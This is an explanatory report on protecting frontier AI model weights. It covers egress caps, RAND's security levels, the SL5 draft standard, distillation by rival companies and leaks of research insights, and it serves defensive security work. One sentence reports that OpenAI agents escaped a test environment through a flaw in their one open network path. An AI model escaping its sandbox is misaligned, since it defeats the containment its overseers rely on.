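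In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary" egress bandwidth controls, which restrict the flow of data out of the environments that hold its model weights. Security systems can block the traffic if unusual bandwidth suggests a theft. That description resembles a volume alarm as much as a hard cap, so an intruder who moved data slowly enough to stay within normal levels might escape notice. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until stealing the weights without being detected first became very difficult, even for someone who had compromised much of the company. The announcement gives no figure for the limits.

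Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes its control on outbound data as experimental and a step toward networks with no outside connection. Setting it up forced the company to learn how data left its internal systems, which also improved detection. Anthropic designed the protections as a whole to stop criminals, corporate spies and similar groups, and put nation-state attackers out of scope. It therefore did not claim that the first version would stop a state intruder.

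By October 2026 Anthropic also had a prototype of a replay-like check. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) reports that the prototype runs on the company's production service and checks that answers come from a specific set of weights. While developing it, the company began signing all its internal token traffic, which caught one rare, harmless fault. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) gives the original purpose as detecting attackers who modify a model after training. A similar check might also reveal data hidden in answers, since in both cases the answers differ from what the real model would have given. Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote both replay papers, but the roadmap does not give the prototype's detection rate, so outsiders cannot compare it with the papers' results.

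Other AI companies may have similar controls. They have good reason to keep the details private, because publishing them could help attackers. Anthropic removed parts of its public roadmap for this reason.

### Copies and traffic outside the limit

A cap on outbound data protects only the copies of the weights on the servers it covers. A company may also keep copies on training servers, in backups, on researchers' machines and with cloud providers. A thief who reached a copy outside the cap could take 1,000 gigabytes in about 22 hours over an ordinary 100-megabit-per-second connection.

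In 2025 Anthropic required outside partners to use security controls equivalent to its own. Its examples include code review, audit logs and penetration tests, but not an egress cap. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that the company's promise to resist corporate espionage has to cover espionage teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all sell cloud computing. A cloud provider's employees might be able to change the network around a customer's servers, so an egress cap in a rented data center depends partly on the provider.

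The limiting device must also be secure, because an intruder who controlled it could raise the cap or report a false total. State intruders have often broken into firewalls and gateways, and a limiting device with many features could have similar flaws. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment through a flaw in the one network path open to them. Redwood Research's design reduces this danger by using several simple counters, but they would not detect data carried out on a portable drive or sent over a second cable.

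Outbound data is harder to cap for research and training than for inference. Answers to customers are small and fairly predictable, while researchers move model versions, experimental results and large datasets between machines. A company that trains one model in two data centers may have to send far more than 10 gigabytes a day between them. Greenblatt suggests putting researchers' servers next to the inference servers, inside a second boundary with its own cap, so that most large transfers stay local. He also suggests training the model in a separate data center and physically carrying the finished weights to the inference building.

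These arrangements slow ordinary work, and staff will ask for exceptions, as they did during Google's migration to BeyondCorp. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments to test how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to move some inference into isolated environments soon.

An intruder who cannot steal the weights can still use the model on the owner's servers. Redwood Research considers this probably much less harmful than theft of the weights, and the owner can end it by evicting the intruder. Until then, a state intruder could have the model write attack programs, which would be small enough to send out under almost any cap on outgoing data.

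## The Security Level 5 standard for model weights

An egress limit deals with only one part of a theft. In 2024 RAND listed 38 methods that could help an attacker steal model weights, including bribery, tampered chips and armed break-ins. It also gave AI companies a five-level scale for judging their defenses, and a group of security engineers has since drafted a standard for the top level.

### RAND's five levels

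RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff at leading AI companies. It sorted attackers into five classes by the resources behind an operation, and each security level corresponds to one class.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, outside reviews of security |
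| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Central control of stored weights, two independent layers of defense |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading states | Hardware limits on output, encryption of weights in use, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight layers |

RAND's most important measures against an intruder who is already inside include keeping fewer copies of the weights and hardening the interfaces to them. Most people who work with a model don't need to read the whole weights file, so the company can make them go through a small program that offers a few simple operations and makes copying difficult.

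The last is confidential computing. The processor keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected area that the machine's administrator cannot read. In the earlier inference service, this should stop an intruder who took over a server from reading the weights in its memory, unless the intruder also controlled the program allowed to use them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next step, but it was not ready for commercial use in mid-2024.

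They disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few tens at most, while others thought a limit that low was unnecessary or unworkable.

### A draft standard for 2028

Several publications have built on RAND's scale. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo) uses RAND's list of attack methods to propose a way to reach the top level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) provides much more engineering detail. It is a version 0.1 draft from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that began in March 2025. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Contributors include security executives from OpenAI and Anthropic, though the task force notes that they do not necessarily endorse everything in the draft.

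The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a general catalog of security controls. It quotes each relevant control and adds what SL5 requires. For example, NIST tells organizations to have two people approve certain commands but lets them choose which ones. The overlay specifies operations on protected models and their encryption keys. For any operation on the weights, one of the two approvers must be a specially vetted custodian. This first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. A company would also need most of the controls in existing high-security standards.

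Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company that is close to automating AI research. Such a company may gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. The public therefore can't reach any part of the SL5 network, and the draft avoids the problem of inference servers that answer customers. RAND thought serving customers at SL5 would require further research.

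### The network and its boundaries

The SL5 network is air-gapped, with no connection to any outside network. It can span several sites and contains smaller isolated networks called Weight Enclaves. Each enclave occupies a single facility and contains the weights and every machine that has to read them directly. Researchers work in the wider SL5 network, which also hosts less sensitive models.

Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices in a row, made by different companies. An eavesdropper has to break both devices, so this variety helps secrecy, unlike the different software on each server in the earlier inference service.

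Enclaves at different sites cannot connect to each other directly. Each enclave has a hardware cap on outgoing data, and anything over the cap has to be moved on an encrypted drive.

Outside data first goes to a staging area physically separate from the internal systems. Software checks it for material designed to corrupt a model during training or trick it during use, and people review what the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues concede that even the best available checks are inadequate against sophisticated adversaries. This intake process may be the weakest part of the air gap, since an AI company needs a lot of outside text and code.

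The buildings follow US government rules for rooms that hold highly classified intelligence. They have continuous walls and no windows except where safety codes require them, and staff cannot bring in wireless devices. Shielding blocks the faint radio signals that computers give off, which an attacker can use to extract information. Staff enter through two interlocking doors so that nobody can slip in behind them.

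### One set of weights from training to internal use

Suppose a company trains a model in one enclave, copies it to a second site and lets its researchers use the model. In the table, a state intruder has a different foothold at each stage.

| Stage | Intruder's foothold | What should stop the intruder | What might reveal the intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting training data | Malicious text in an outside dataset | Isolation and screening in the staging area | Human review of flagged data |
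| Training | The host computer that controls the AI chips | Chips that block the host from their memory and reject unsigned code | A failed software check, recorded in a tamper-evident log |
| Copying to the second site | One administrator's account | The need for a second approver | An approval request that the second person did not expect |
| Internal use | A researcher's machine | An interface that returns answers but not weights, and the cap | Unusual traffic leaving the enclave |
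| Removing a copy | A machine in the wider network | No outside connection | Logs and colleagues, if someone tries to carry it out |

The training stage depends on special hardware. A host computer normally controls an AI chip, so an intruder who takes over the host may be able to read the chip's memory. Under the draft, the weights reach the chip encrypted. The chip blocks the host's access to the relevant memory, decrypts the weights, does the calculation and encrypts the result before restoring access. Each chip also has a secret key, installed at the factory, which it uses to prove what software it is running. Chips check one another this way before exchanging data.

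An intruder might still combine several permitted operations, each harmless alone, into a forbidden one. For example, if one operation copies numbers into a temporary area and another sends out whatever is there, the two together could leak the weights. Thiergart and colleagues suggest allowing operations only in an approved order, or packaging them into larger programs that engineers have checked as a whole.

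Current chips do not meet all these requirements. The memory protection on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips relies partly on the host's processor, and chip makers do not promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks. Chip makers have to add such protections before a design goes to the factory, so AI companies need to ask for them years in advance.

During internal use, the model may write and run its own experiments. These run on confined machines outside the enclave, so that unreviewed code never runs next to the weights. An intruder on those machines could see research results but could not open the weight files. The second approval at the copying stage works only if one stolen signing key is not enough to forge both approvals.

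### People and suppliers

The draft divides staff into five levels by what they can access. Everyone completes a private version of the form that the US government uses for security clearances, and the company interviews both candidates for the top two levels and people who know them. Only staff at the highest level can enter the protected areas unescorted, and two authorized people must be present at all times.

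From the third level up, employees have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on outside work. Such rules would have applied to Linwei Ding's dealings with Chinese companies while he worked at Google, although a thief might not report them. Private companies lack the government's access to records and intelligence, so Thiergart and colleagues think companies may need official help.

For hardware, the draft calls for X-rays and electrical tests of critical parts, security checks on suppliers and their subcontractors, and more than one supplier where possible. These checks may miss a well-hidden backdoor. But if a tampered update like the one for Orion got into the SL5 network, it could not contact an outside server for instructions.

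### Containment or a stronger perimeter

Most of the draft's measures, including the air gap, walls, vetting and inspections, strengthen the perimeter to keep the adversary out. The enclaves, the chips designed not to trust other components, and the cap on outgoing data are for the case where an adversary has already got in. An enclave's boundary serves both purposes, because it contains an intruder in the wider network and is also a perimeter around the weights.

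Containment is strongest close to the weights. The chips should protect them even on a compromised host, and the cap should work even if nobody notices the theft. The draft pays much less attention to finding and removing an intruder. It refers to NIST's controls for monitoring and incident response but adds little to them, perhaps because a company could set these up later. It reports no red-team results like CISA's, so it doesn't show how long a state would need to defeat the defenses a company might build.

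### Open questions and the cost to research

Thiergart and colleagues list three main uncertainties: whether private vetting is good enough, whether software can reliably detect malicious data, and whether any long-distance link can be secured against a state, even with several encryption devices in a row. They would relax the courier rule if someone showed that such links were safe.

The rule could make it impossible to train one model at several sites, because machines that train a model together have to keep exchanging updates. An exchange every ten seconds would come to 8,640 a day, whereas the draft's speculative alternative is one a day by courier.

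Researchers would also be unable to write and run code interactively inside an enclave, because all code there has to pass tests and be signed first. If that took 30 minutes, a researcher studying the model's inner workings who made 20 changes a day would spend ten hours waiting. Automated testing could shorten the delay, but the tests would have to catch whatever a human reviewer might have noticed.

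The draft does not specify the size of its cap on outgoing data. It lets a company's own security chief certify a building, which may provide less assurance than government approval. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may limit how closely employers can monitor staff. According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, companies on their present course will probably not reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research.

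### Whether a file in daily use can be kept from a state

Some of RAND's experts claimed that no system could be a significant obstacle to a top-priority state operation, while others thought SL3 would be enough against anyone. The pessimists' view is understandable, because a file in daily use needs machines that can read it, suppliers to make those machines and people to run them. A state can spend several years trying to bribe a custodian, threaten an engineer's family, get its own candidate hired and tamper with a shipment of chips, and it needs only one chain of such attacks to succeed. Some security practitioners add that companies rarely accept strict isolation and tend to adopt something cheaper and call it equivalent.

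RAND defines SL5 as a system that could "plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations, not all of them. Even the most capable states can run only a handful of these operations, so a defense that forces a state to use one has already deterred many lesser attempts. Weights are also easier to protect than most secrets because people can use them without being able to copy them. To steal the weights, a corrupt engineer who can question the model still has to get a huge file past the cap on outgoing data and out of the building.

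The reply is fairly convincing for theft over a network but less so for theft by people. The encrypted drives that carry weights between sites bypass the cap, and each one may hold the whole model. A state that recruited a courier and obtained the key would need nothing else to steal it. To have a 90 percent chance of keeping the weights secure for two years, the owner would have to limit the combined risk from all such routes to about 5 percent a year, and nobody has shown how to measure a risk that small. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

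### What is publicly known about weight theft

On 30 September 2026, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to illegally access the companies' model weights, and for details of their defenses. Alper reported in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that few thefts of weights were known. The companies and the Chinese embassy did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

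The short public record of thefts is weak evidence that they are rare. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company might also keep a theft secret or lack the logs to tell whether one had happened.

### Distillation through ordinary access

A rival can acquire some of a model's abilities without its weights. In distillation, the rival sends the model many questions and trains another model on the answers. The resulting imitation may be weaker in areas the questions did not cover.

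According to NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), six Chinese companies have done this to American models: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that the companies have extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and used proxy services called "transfer stations" to get around regional restrictions. Their software allegedly switched to another route when one was blocked, and tested the models' answers for signs that the American companies had tampered with them.

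*Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* (Shepard and Eastland, July 2026) reports that China denies its developers have used distillation unfairly. The dates in the US account also need explaining. The agencies say DeepSeek copied from GPT-5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or the dates may be wrong.

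A cap on outgoing data would not stop distillation. A billion tokens of plain text take up about 4 gigabytes, less than half the 10-gigabyte daily cap in the earlier example, and the company wants its customers to receive answers. NSA, CISA and FBI instead recommend that companies look for suspicious patterns, such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and share what they find. They also suggest subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers, though an honest customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers.

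The SL5 draft treats a model's outputs as something to protect. Outsiders cannot query a model on an air-gapped network, but this protection ends once the company gives them access to the model.

### Leaks of algorithmic insights

Intruders can also steal the methods a company used to build the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these algorithmic insights: techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements meant that the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a rival who stole two years' worth of improvements could reach the same performance with about an eighth of the computing power.

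Insights are harder to contain than weights because they are small and exist in many places, including code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Someone can give one away in a conversation or leave it visible on a screen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 methods of attack. The people they consulted thought the methods that exploit staff and careless procedures were highly feasible even for the least capable attackers. Stolen weights can also reveal some insights.

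The main defense proposed for insights is compartmentalization, which applies segmentation to people as well as machines, so that each researcher learns only part of the whole. The five proposed levels of protection for insights correspond to RAND's levels for weights. The first two are close to ordinary good practice, and the third adds formal classification of information and a program to detect insider threats. At the top two levels, a company may have to restrict researchers' travel and communications and may need government help with vetting.

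These restrictions would probably disrupt daily work more than guarding the weights does, because researchers can use a model without seeing its weights but cannot easily improve a method without knowing how it works. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore accept that a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its insights.
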